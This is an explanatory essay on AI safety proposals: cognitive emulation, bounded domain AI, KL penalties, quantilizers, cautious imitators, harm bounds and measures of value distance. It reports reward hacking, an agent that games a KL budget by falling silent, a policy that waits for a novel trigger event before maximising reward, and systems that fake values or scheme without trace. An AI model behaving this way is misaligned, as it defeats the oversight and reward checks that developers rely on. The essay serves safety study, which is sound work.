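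If they are right, a cap on memory does little to help regulators judge whether a system is a tool or another mind. But regulators can easily measure memory, and there is no agreed test they could use instead for conscious understanding. A system without such understanding could also still be very good at breaking into computers.

### Cognitive emulation

Restrictions work poorly on a system whose abilities nobody can predict. *Cognitive Emulation*, a post published in February 2023 by the London start-up Conjecture, proposes building systems that are predictable from the start. The company wants a system that plays chess well for the same reasons that people do. It wants builders to be able to say in advance what such systems can and cannot do, but it does not expect the systems to be fully aligned and would not leave them unsupervised.

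The emulation is logical rather than physical, meaning that the system follows the steps of human thought, and either a neural network or ordinary code can carry them out. Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone understanding why, which includes most modern machine learning and a good deal of human intuition. Builders would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where they used it. The company compares this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe" when the usual memory guarantees do not apply.

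Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) sketches how developers would build such a machine. They would break a task into explicit steps, use ordinary software where they could, and train small language models for the steps that needed them. A person would stay involved throughout. For example, a company might build a system to handle refund requests. A small model reads the customer's message, ordinary code looks up the order, a written rule determines whether the customer qualifies, another model drafts a reply, and an employee approves it. If a customer wrongly gets a refund, the employee can find the step that failed and fix it.

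Builders hope to keep the whole system within the human range of ability by understanding its parts. Conjecture argues that societies have long experience of what people can do and how they go wrong, and that laws and institutions implicitly depend on agents having roughly human ability. It does not claim that people are especially safe. Its proposed test of success is whether an organisation could replace its human workers with these systems without its behaviour changing much.

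The systems should also be easy to redirect. People can devote themselves to a scientific experiment or to finishing a video game as fast as possible, and Conjecture expects human-like reasoning to be similarly adaptable without bringing human desires and emotions. This is the least certain part of the plan, because people keep their values when they take a new job, and it is unclear whether skill at reasoning can be cleanly separated from having desires.

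### Copying a brain instead

Whole-brain emulation is an older proposal for making a machine with human limits. Researchers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and the connections between them, then simulate the brain on a computer. An accurate copy would think as that person did, with the same memory, skills and values, so it would begin with no capability gap and almost no value gap.

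People would trust an emulated brain because they trusted the person and the copying process, although they might understand the simulation no better than a living brain. With cognitive emulation, their trust would come from being able to inspect the system itself. Conjecture considers cognitive emulation much cleaner.

An error in copying a brain might be hard to find. If a scan slightly changed how the person reacted to power, the copy might pass every interview and still behave badly once it was in charge of something. With a system built from explicit steps, investigators could at least examine the steps for the error. But the great advantage of copying a brain is that nobody has to work out how people think, whereas cognitive emulation requires a good deal of that knowledge. Neither method would stop the owner from running the result at a thousand times human speed.

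### Objections to cognitive emulation

Readers of the original post complained that it contained no method. Conjecture had withheld technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. One commenter called the post a list of desirable properties rather than a research agenda, and another asked for a single concrete line of research. A more sympathetic reader replied that hardly anyone knows how to align AI, so it was worth having a proposal that was very different and not obviously bad.

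The July introduction answered part of the complaint, but not the hardest part. Handling a refund is easy to divide into steps, but a biologist's work includes steps like "think of a promising hypothesis", which nobody can yet break down much further. The builders could give such a step to a large language model, but most of the system's ability would then come from the part they did not understand. If they left it to a person instead, the system would not do the work people most want from advanced AI.

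Conjecture concedes that its path to general AI would be slower. It cites the chess program Deep Blue, which needed a lot of specialised human design and was far weaker than AlphaZero, whose design is in some ways simpler. Some readers thought the company had started years too late to compete with ordinary deep learning. One reader replied that a rival project to sequence the human genome used a different method, started almost seven years later and finished at about the same time. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because the leading AI models keep improving, while the genome stayed the same length. Cognitive emulation would probably need a law against the faster method, or customers willing to pay more for a system they could understand.

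It is also unclear where the human range ends. Conjecture wants to keep a system within it, but nobody knows how good human reasoning could become with unlimited patience, perfect notes and a thousand years to think. A system could take only steps a person could follow and still reach conclusions no person would reach in a lifetime. Understanding its parts might not reveal this in advance, just as a complete map of a two-year-old's brain might not show what she could do at 30. The company's co-founder Connor Leahy conceded in a 2023 interview that making such a system superhuman would probably be straightforward, and disastrous. The limit therefore depends on the people who run the system, and Conjecture says its design would not prevent misuse.

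Other readers questioned whether societies know how to manage agents of human ability. One pointed to corporations, including AI companies, whose leaders race ahead despite the danger. Another replied that food and medicine are far safer than they were in Victorian times. Both have a point, but regulators had generations to improve food safety, and they were dealing with people, who cannot rapidly make huge numbers of copies of themselves as an AI could.

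By December 2024 Conjecture was calling its approach "cognitive software" and had published a roadmap for it, but the roadmap is not evidence that the approach works. The key claim is that builders can predict the upper limit of a system's abilities in skilled, open-ended work. They could test this by publishing their predictions beforehand and inviting outsiders to try to make the system exceed them.

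### Limiting a system to one domain

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a March 2025 proposal by Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis, drops the requirement that a system stay near human level. A bounded AI could have very large effects, but only within a chosen domain and under set constraints. He gives the existing example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and has removed obstacles for biologists. He does not expect it to cause a catastrophe on its own.

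Before using such a system, developers would have to establish how large its effects could be, and how reliably people could interrupt them, both inside and outside its domain. One of Mateusz's examples is a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It would need to understand the scientific literature, search possible molecules and run tests on cells or lab-grown miniature organs. Its designers would keep it from modelling human psychology well and from knowing enough computer engineering to copy itself elsewhere. A person or a non-AI program would check each experiment before it began.

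Mateusz uses the term "Goldilocks Zone" for the range of systems that are capable enough to be very useful but not enough to be catastrophic. He is not sure that this zone exists. It is likely to be narrow where the same ability is both useful and dangerous. A system that can search for molecules that cure a disease can also search for molecules that poison people, even if it knows nothing about psychology. He counts medical research among these high-risk domains and wants stronger safeguards there.

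As evidence that an AI can be strong in one ability and weak in another, he noted that OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses well. He warned that such gaps might not last, and the leading models have improved greatly since. Their abilities are still uneven, but this helps little because they are especially strong at programming, which a system would need to escape. Designers would have to create the gaps themselves, for example by leaving politics and social life out of a drug-research model's training data.

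Mateusz treats cognitive emulation as a special case of bounded AI. Conjecture hopes such systems would greatly accelerate alignment research, but Mateusz would not let a bounded system automate that research as a whole, because people understand the field too poorly to set reliable bounds in it. He would allow smaller tasks that people can check. He also worries that a very capable system might scheme without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

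A commenter objected that bounded AI would help only if nobody built anything more powerful, and that a world sensible enough to refrain would not be in an AI race. Mateusz replied that how people weigh risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI they already have. If bounded systems were already discovering drugs and guiding surgical robots, voters might see less reason to risk an unbounded one, but a company that built one anyway could still expect to sell it.

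## Does staying close to human behaviour make an AI safe?

Developers can train a powerful model and limit how far its behaviour departs from human behaviour, instead of building a machine that reasons as people do. This distance has an exact definition, and developers often use it in training. Limiting it can guarantee that rare harms stay fairly rare, but gives much weaker protection over long tasks and in situations unlike any in the training data.

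### How training penalises departure

A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A base policy is a model of how people normally act, and a trained system may differ from it only by a limited amount. For a language model, the base policy is usually an earlier version of the same model that has learned to imitate human writing but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

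The usual measure of departure is KL divergence. If the trained system takes action a with probability π(a), and the base policy takes it with probability b(a), then

KL(π‖b) = Σ π(a) × ln( π(a) / b(a) )

The sum is over all actions, and the result is in nats because the logarithm is natural. Suppose the base policy answers a complaint with a refund half the time and with an apology the other half. If training raises the share of refunds to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. If the trained system ever does something the base policy never does, such as threatening the customer, the divergence is infinite.

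In the standard method, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, developers subtract β × KL from the system's reward, where β sets the price of departing from the base. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the policy that ideal training would produce:

π(a) = b(a) × exp( R(a) / β ) / Z

R(a) is the reward for the action, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If one answer scores two points more than another and β is 1, training multiplies the odds in its favour by about 7. If β is 0.1, it multiplies them by 485 million, so a weak penalty hardly constrains the system.

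Developers need the penalty because the reward is only a proxy for what they want. The reward often comes from a model trained to score answers, using examples that the base policy produced. Its scores are less reliable for answers unlike those examples, and a system can learn to exploit the errors, which is called reward hacking. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty keeps a system's answers within the range that the reward model scores accurately, but also limits how much the system can learn.

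Staying close to the base policy does not prevent scoring errors on outputs near that policy. If two answers are equally likely under the base policy, optimisation favours the one with the higher score, even if it is worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example in which the base policy earns a true reward of 0.31. With one faulty score, unrestricted optimisation raised the true reward to 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40, while a method that limited departure from the base ended at 0.60. With a second faulty score, which overrated a bad output close to the base, even the limited method fell to 0.04.

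The base policy may also be unsafe. *Safety Instincts* (2025) describes training models to resist attempts to extract harmful answers. With a weak penalty for moving away from the base model, a model resisted 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on a reasoning test and 3.7 on a programming test. With a penalty 100 times stronger, it stayed closer to the base model and resisted only 93.6%. With a penalty in between, it resisted 98.3% and had the best general abilities.

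### Choosing from the best of what people would do

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter kind of limit in a 2016 workshop paper. Her quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, ranks the actions the base policy might take by how useful they seem, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. Suppose a firm wants an AI to make money on the stock market. An unrestricted optimiser might crash the market if that made the most money. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would in effect collect 1,000 plans that human traders might propose, rank them by expected profit, and pick one of the top ten at random.

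The guarantee takes two steps to derive:

1. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under the base policy. To make their probabilities add up to one, the quantilizer divides each by q. It gives all other actions a probability of zero, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.
2. Let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm. Since no probability has grown by more than a factor of 1/q, neither has the sum.

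If people would cause a disaster once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most once in 10,000. The risk would be that high only if every disastrous action were in the top 1%, as might happen where reckless actions score highest. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are disastrous. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

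A reader of *Explained Simply*, a post about quantilizers on the discussion site LessWrong, asked whether a superintelligence could fill the list of candidate plans with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan. Another replied that the superintelligence only chooses among samples from a model of what people would do, so a thousand variations would just divide up the probability that people would choose that plan. A developer could approximate this by drawing 100 answers from a language model and keeping the best. The chance that a given harmful answer is among them is at most 100 times its chance in a single draw.

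*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes explicit the assumption that the guarantee depends on. It divides an action's true value into a stated score and a hidden part that nobody wrote down. Quantilizers offer the best guarantee if the hidden part can be a large loss but not a large gain. Suppose that half of people's actions bring a hidden gain of 1,000 and the other half bring a hidden loss of 1,000. These average out to zero across people's actions, but a quantilizer whose top 1% contains only actions with the hidden loss loses 1,000 every time. If hidden gains and losses can be of any size, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

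Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the stated goal was slightly wrong. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary optimiser leaned forward until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the optimiser in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of human games, so they only approximated the ones in the theory.

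Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly when they act repeatedly. If a system chooses from the top 1% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 100^10, or 10^20, times as likely as it is for people. Ranking whole ten-step plans would restore the guarantee, but developers would need a good model of the plans people make. Risk also accumulates across separate uses. If each use has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, 10,000 uses have a 63% chance of at least one, compared with 1% if people had done the work.

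MIRI also argued that a quantilizer would avoid handing its task to an unrestricted optimiser if doing so would be very unusual under the base policy. This was more reassuring in 2015 than it is today, because programmers now routinely hand work to AI agents.

### How much a small KL distance allows

A quantilizer caps the factor by which any action's probability can rise above its probability under the base policy, whereas a KL limit caps only the average logarithm of that factor. If the base policy takes an action with probability p, making that action certain requires a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats. This is about 20.7 nats for a one-in-a-billion action, and making the action a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats.

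A quantilizer with q = 0.01 always stays within ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of its base. A system whose only constraint was to stay within 4.6 nats of the same base could take an action that the base takes one time in a million 38% of the time, while the quantilizer could take it at most 0.01% of the time. Two systems can therefore be equally far from human behaviour by this measure and carry very different risks.

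For a language model, each token is an action, and the divergences add up across tokens. Even a small average of 0.01 nats per token reaches 20.7 nats after about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages of text. In a task of a million tokens, about 0.00002 nats per token is enough to reach the same total.

A participant in *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, another LessWrong discussion, suspects that the penalty works mainly at the level of sentences, so it stops a model from writing gibberish but not from writing "long beautiful paragraphs" that end in a decision to cheat. The post is more hopeful, suggesting that training in small steps makes bizarre solutions less likely, such as blowing up a burning building because that is the fastest way to get someone's grandmother out. It also concedes that developers want to limit changes in outcomes rather than in actions. A small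 change in an action can greatly change the outcome. For example, an order to pay the wrong account looks almost the same as an order to pay the right one.

How much a KL penalty helps also depends on how large the errors in the reward can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, distributed like human heights, with heavy-tailed errors, distributed like incomes, where a few values are enormous. When the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can make the model much more useful, but when they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

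For example, suppose a reward model overrates by a million points an action that humans take one time in a billion. A system can take that action 1% of the time and raise its average score by 10,000 points while diverging from human behaviour by only 0.15 nats. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, but they warn that later sources of reward may not.

### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

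Keeping an AI close to a base policy keeps it close to human behaviour only if the base policy imitates people well. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this condition fails in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but an imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% because it cannot rule the action out. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

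Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express about how people act. It prefers simple hypotheses, and each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's starting weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis that predicts people's actions well.
2. Write a second one that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, such as the first day on which a company has more AI agents than employees. After that, it predicts whatever actions earn nearly the highest possible reward.
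3. The event has never happened, so all past data fit both hypotheses equally well. If the second needs Δ more bits of program, it keeps at least 1/2^Δ of the first one's weight.
4. A system that waits for the event and then maximises its reward is doing something the imitator considered possible. Its total divergence from the imitator is at most about Δ bits, or 0.69 × Δ nats.

If the extra program takes 1,000 bits, the switch adds at most 693 nats of divergence. Over a million tokens, this is about 0.0007 nats per token, so an ordinary penalty would barely discourage it. This is true even if the people in the training data would never behave that way. Simple new events become rarer as the training data grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

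The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it. The result is worrying only if getting nearly maximal reward is bad for people, for example because the surest way to do so is to seize control of the reward. Nobody can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real language model.

Researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's base policy. A second program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's total KL divergence from the base policy could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

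With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, and silence left room for many more replies. The agent used much of its budget at the start to move the conversation into this pattern. After a few empty exchanges, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent attempted the same thing with moderate success. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained base model over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

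A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that would otherwise happen in one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a worried student with silence, so the agent's behaviour was probably further from real teachers' than from Mixtral's. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, at least as large a share of replies were empty, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total divergence rather than the average per token.

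The experiment is small, and its outcome, a silent teacher, is not catastrophic. The theorem needs high-reward behaviour to be simple in general, which the result does not confirm because silence just happened to be simple. But the experiment does show an agent turning a small early departure into a large change in everything that follows.

A reader of the LessWrong post on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested checking summaries of an AI's behaviour as well as its individual tokens. The summary "The teacher says nothing for the whole lesson" would look odd even if each silence looked normal. The reader had not tested this, and a capable system might behave harmfully in ways that sound ordinary in a summary.

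Many developers now use weaker limits than the one in the experiment. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models had a KL penalty, but some later research on reasoning has dropped it. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) removes the penalty, citing a finding that models can perform better without it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically resets the policy from which it measures departure. If an action's odds double between resets, ten resets multiply its odds by about 1,000, though the penalty never measures more than one doubling. Dropping the limit matters less in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, than in work that only a fallible reward model can score.

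### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would replace the base policy with a more cautious one. It keeps a set of plausible models of how people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator uses what is left over to ask a person. Suppose an assistant receives an unusual invoice and has two plausible models of its employer:

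| Action | Model A | Model B | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | 69% | 40% | 40% |
| Query the invoice | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Empty the account | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask a person | – | – | 30% |

An ordinary imitator that averaged the two models would assign a 0.5% probability to emptying the account, which a trained system could amplify. The cautious imitator assigns it zero probability, and a system trained under any finite KL limit must keep it at zero. In general, if the set includes a correct model of the person, the cautious imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the person's actual probability of taking it. A system within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person.

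The chance that the imitator asks for help falls towards zero over time, though people may have to answer many questions first. The greater difficulty is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Developers could compare several trained models instead, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

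Developers can also apply this caution to the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes retraining a reward model so it no longer overrates unfamiliar answers. Systems trained with it did better without a KL penalty than with one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves a similar benefit for picking the best of several answers, but only in a simplified setting.

### Bounding harm instead of distance

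Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Cohen's co-authors, has also proposed limiting the probability of harm directly. His *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* describes an AI that keeps track of all the theories of the world that fit its data and rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm. More exactly, the AI multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm under that theory, and rejects the action if any result exceeds a threshold.

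Suppose an AI is considering whether to release a modified mosquito that does not carry malaria. Under a theory with 99% probability, the chance of ecological disaster is one in 100,000, while under a theory with 1% probability, it is one half. An AI that relied on the more likely theory would release the mosquito. Bengio's AI, with a risk threshold of 0.1%, would refuse, because 1% of one half is 0.5%.

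Bengio expects a real system to approximate this with neural networks, which will make mistakes. If the AI takes a false theory seriously, it will probably just be too cautious. The dangerous mistake is to overlook a true theory that predicts harm. To reduce this risk, he wants the AI to consider every theory in the scientific literature that fits the data, so that it would miss only theories that people had also missed. This is less reassuring for a system far more capable than people, which could act in ways that no human theory covers.

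*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) turns the idea into a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm is never more than

(largest value of theory's probability × its predicted chance of harm) / (δ × starting probability of the true theory)

Suppose the true theory started with a probability of one in 1,000, and δ is 1%. To guarantee that the chance of harm is below one in 1,000, the threshold would have to be one in 100 million. The 0.1% threshold in the mosquito example would guarantee nothing, because it puts the upper limit on the probability of harm at 100, and no probability can exceed one. A strict enough threshold might block most useful actions, and nobody knows what starting probability the true theory had.

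Still, a bound on harm addresses the danger more directly than staying close to human behaviour does. It would let an AI design a molecule that no chemist would think of, provided no plausible theory predicted serious harm. It would also forbid harmful actions that people often take. But the AI would need a good understanding of the world and of what counts as harm, whereas an imitator needs only examples of what people do.

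### The price of staying close

Staying close to human behaviour protects people least against common human faults. If 1% of employees would hide a serious mistake, and hiding it scores well, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could hide its mistakes every time without breaking its guarantee. Developers could build the base policy from the behaviour of unusually honest people, but they would have to find such people and record enough of what they do.

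A limit strict enough to prevent reward hacking may also prevent improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares different strengths of penalty for departing from a known safe policy. Across ten runs and two measures of distance, when the best behaviour was far from the safe policy, there was often no penalty strength that stopped the hacking and still let the system reach that behaviour. The paper's alternative method did nearly as well as training on the true reward, but it needs initial data that contain no hacking.

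*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a system can improve on present performance by optimising an imperfect reward gently and staying near a baseline, but that a sufficiently capable system that maximises the same reward would cause a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues hope for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" from their cautious imitator, but do not claim it would reach the highest levels of performance.

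A quantilizer limits the probability of brilliant actions as well as harmful ones. If a human mathematician has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing down the proof of a famous conjecture, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. Its developer could lower q to one in a billion and perhaps get the proof, but a disaster that people would cause one time in a billion could then become certain.

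## How far can an AI's values differ from human values before the difference is dangerous?

Limits on behaviour can stop an AI from doing things that people would never do, but they also stop it from doing much better than people. A developer who wants better-than-human performance has to let the system pursue goals by its own methods, and those goals are unlikely to match human ones exactly. Some researchers think almost any mismatch would be disastrous in a powerful enough system. Others point out that people already live with neighbours, employers and governments whose values differ from their own.

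### The fragility of value

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) makes the best-known case against tolerating any gap between an AI's values and ours. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom. It might find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real, so it would be satisfied with feeling that it had helped a friend when it had not. In both cases, one missing value makes the future nearly worthless. Yudkowsky argues that there is more than one value whose omission could do this, though he does not claim that every omission would.

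Yudkowsky would welcome a future full of strange beings whose pursuits he could not understand, but he thinks it will come about only if the minds that shape it want things like novelty and discovery. One objection is that any intelligent mind would dislike repetition, because trying new things is useful. He replies that most minds would explore only until they had found a good option and then stick with it, just as an oil company stops drilling test wells once it has found a rich field. He considers wanting novelty for its own sake a peculiarity that evolution gave humans.

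These examples show that leaving out some human values would be terrible, but they do not show that an AI trained on human data would be likely to leave out boredom, or what would happen if it cared about novelty slightly less than people do.

### What happens to goods that nobody mentioned

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. All the features compete for limited resources. The paper proves that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, because the robot could otherwise trade whatever remained of it for more of a feature it was told to increase.

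That need not be a disaster. The theorem gives two conditions under which the robot will eventually push total value below any level one cares to name:

- Changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, so people cannot make up for an endless loss of one good with gains in another.
- At least one unmentioned feature can fall low enough to do that much damage.

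Suppose a town has 12 units of resources to divide among food, housing and leisure, and the true value of a division is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. An equal split of (4, 4, 4) scores 6. A system told only about food and housing chooses (6, 6, 0), which scores about 4.9. The loss is serious but limited, the same as if the town's budget had shrunk from 12 to 8 and been divided equally.

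Now suppose value is instead the sum of the natural logarithms of food, housing and leisure. The equal split scores 4.2. As leisure approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the total is −3.3 with 0.001 units of leisure and −10.2 with a millionth of a unit. With only 12 units to divide, no amount of food and housing can compensate.

In both cases, the system's objective omits the same good and the system takes it away, but the harm of having none of it differs. With square roots, having none does only limited harm, so the second condition fails. An incomplete objective is therefore not enough to make value fragile. The omitted good must also be something people cannot do without, more like breathable air than opera, and the system must be able to remove nearly all of it.

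Giving a good the wrong weight does much less harm than omitting it. If the system's objective includes all three goods but gives leisure half its proper weight, the system chooses (4.8, 4.8, 2.4) under the logarithmic rule. For the town, that is equivalent to losing about 5% of its budget.

The system might also have an extra goal. *On the fragility of values*, an online essay, argues that a system maximising human utility plus something else could still produce a good world. On this view, values are fairly robust once fully specified, and specifying them is the fragile step. If the town's system also wanted paperclips, and valued them in the same way as the other goods, it would choose (3, 3, 3) and spend the last three units, a quarter of the people's budget, on paperclips.

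This depends on extra paperclips becoming less valuable to the system as it makes more of them. Suppose instead that each unit of paperclips is worth one point, however many there are, while each of three human goods is worth the square root of its amount. With a budget of 12 units, the system would spend a quarter of a unit on each human good and 11.25 units on paperclips. If the budget grew to 12 million, the human goods would still get three quarters of a unit in total.

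### Do human values fill a region?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that human values fill a region, rather than being a single point that an AI must hit. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values lie inside this region, a future shaped by that AI should be no worse in expectation than one shaped by other people.

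Grace sees a larger region around this one, containing values that society can keep in line with incentives. Many ill-intentioned people behave well because they would not gain from crime. She expects this outer region to be smaller for more capable beings, presumably because they would have less to fear from punishment. She also accepts that someone might lose a great deal if the future is not shaped by their own values, but they would lose about as much if other people were in charge. Alignment therefore does not have to be perfect, but nobody knows how close it has to be.

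Grace thinks AI could come close to human values by learning from examples. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but programs trained on photographs hardly ever do. Almost none of the computer-generated faces she had looked at were badly wrong, though one was "neon green goo". She thinks leaving out boredom is the kind of mistake people make when they write down human values from memory, and that more data would make the remaining errors smaller. Her main reservation is that a system might understand its situation and only pretend to have the values its developers wanted, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

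A weakness of Grace's analogy is that it suits imitators better than optimisers. A program that generates faces is meant to produce typical ones, but an AI that maximised its learned values would search for whatever scored highest. Searching for the picture that a face-recognition program scores highest can produce something nobody would call a face. Grace's partial answer is that useful systems need not be thorough optimisers. A system could work towards making a shop profitable without taking every opportunity to increase profits, and owners might prefer this because it would surprise them less.

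In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Ali Minai also takes people as the standard. He wants an AI's behaviour to be acceptable to almost everyone it affects, almost all the time, as we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals. He thinks this is the most anyone can achieve, because the autonomy and creativity that make a system useful also enable it to deceive and disobey.

Rare lapses add up across many copies. If a million copies of an AI each made 50 decisions a day and 99.99% of those decisions were acceptable, they would make 5,000 unacceptable ones a day.

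### Would people do any better with that much power?

An AI that would rule no worse than other people is reassuring only if people would rule well. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether the argument that values are fragile also counts against humans. As he describes it, two similar goals may agree in familiar situations, but an extreme optimiser searches far beyond those situations, where the goals no longer agree. This reasoning does not depend on the optimiser being a machine.

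Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse the values that Yudkowsky uses as examples of ruin, such as being content with pleasant experiences that have no connection to reality. Moral philosophies that agree in everyday life can also disagree in extreme cases. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. Both would fund a hospital, but with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might prefer it empty.

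People might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith considers this a strong and convenient assumption that still needs a defence. Without it, the argument for fragility implies that nobody should trust anyone else with the future. It also implies that people shouldn't trust even their future selves, because reading a book might change their values slightly.

Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion and doubts several of the argument's premises. He thinks a great many people would do far better than a machine that wanted only paperclips. He suggests that much of the apparent danger comes from assuming that an agent, human or AI, has total power. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they live together partly because laws, rival institutions and the threat of resistance stop anyone from imposing their values on everyone else.

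However, a balance of power among AI systems would not be enough to protect people. Carlsmith points out that several AIs with alien goals could keep one another in check and still leave humans with nothing, so someone who cares about people must have enough power to protect them.

A reader of the essay replied that adding more agents with different values isn't bad in itself. Population growth adds billions of such agents, yet the reader doubted that people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of eight billion. The comparison applies only to AIs that are at most moderately more powerful than people and are neither warlike nor united against humans.

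Grace's region therefore seems a sensible standard for an AI that shares power with others. But it is much too lenient for an AI that would hold all the power, since few people would give a randomly chosen stranger permanent control of the world.

### Measuring the distance between goals

If safety depends on how close an AI's values are to human ones, developers need a way to measure the distance. KL divergence compares behaviour, but systems with different goals can behave identically. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three destinations. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. It goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred destination.

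Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the goals themselves, written as reward functions. A reward function gives a number to every step a system might take, from one state of the world to another. Their measure, called EPIC, has three stages:

1. Remove "potential shaping" from both functions. This means bonuses for entering a state that matching charges for leaving it cancel out, so they never affect which behaviour is best.
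2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen collection of steps.
3. Set the distance D equal to √((1 − ρ)/2).

Two goals whose scores are proportional have an EPIC distance of 0, even if one is scored out of 10 and the other out of 100. Exactly opposite goals have a distance of 1, and a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that EPIC also ignores any constant added to every reward in one function.

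EPIC comes with a guarantee about outcomes. Suppose a system behaves in the best possible way for its own goal. Measured by the human goal, its total reward falls short of the best possible by at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the human rewards, and γ is how much a reward at the next step counts compared with one now. K is larger when the chosen collection poorly covers the steps that the two best policies would take.

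If ‖R‖ is 1, γ is 0.99 and K is 10, a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 160 points. Even a system that earned one point at every step forever would collect only 100 points after discounting. The guarantee is therefore of little use unless the distance is tiny. It is likely to be weakest for a very capable system, which may take steps that are rare in any collection.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of measures with stronger guarantees. A small STARC distance guarantees that pursuing the wrong goal causes little loss, even in the worst case, and a large distance guarantees that the loss could be large. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other measure with both properties must agree with theirs to within constant factors, and that EPIC has neither property under their definition of loss. Because STARC measures take account of how the environment responds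 to actions, users have to know how the environment works, which EPIC does not require.

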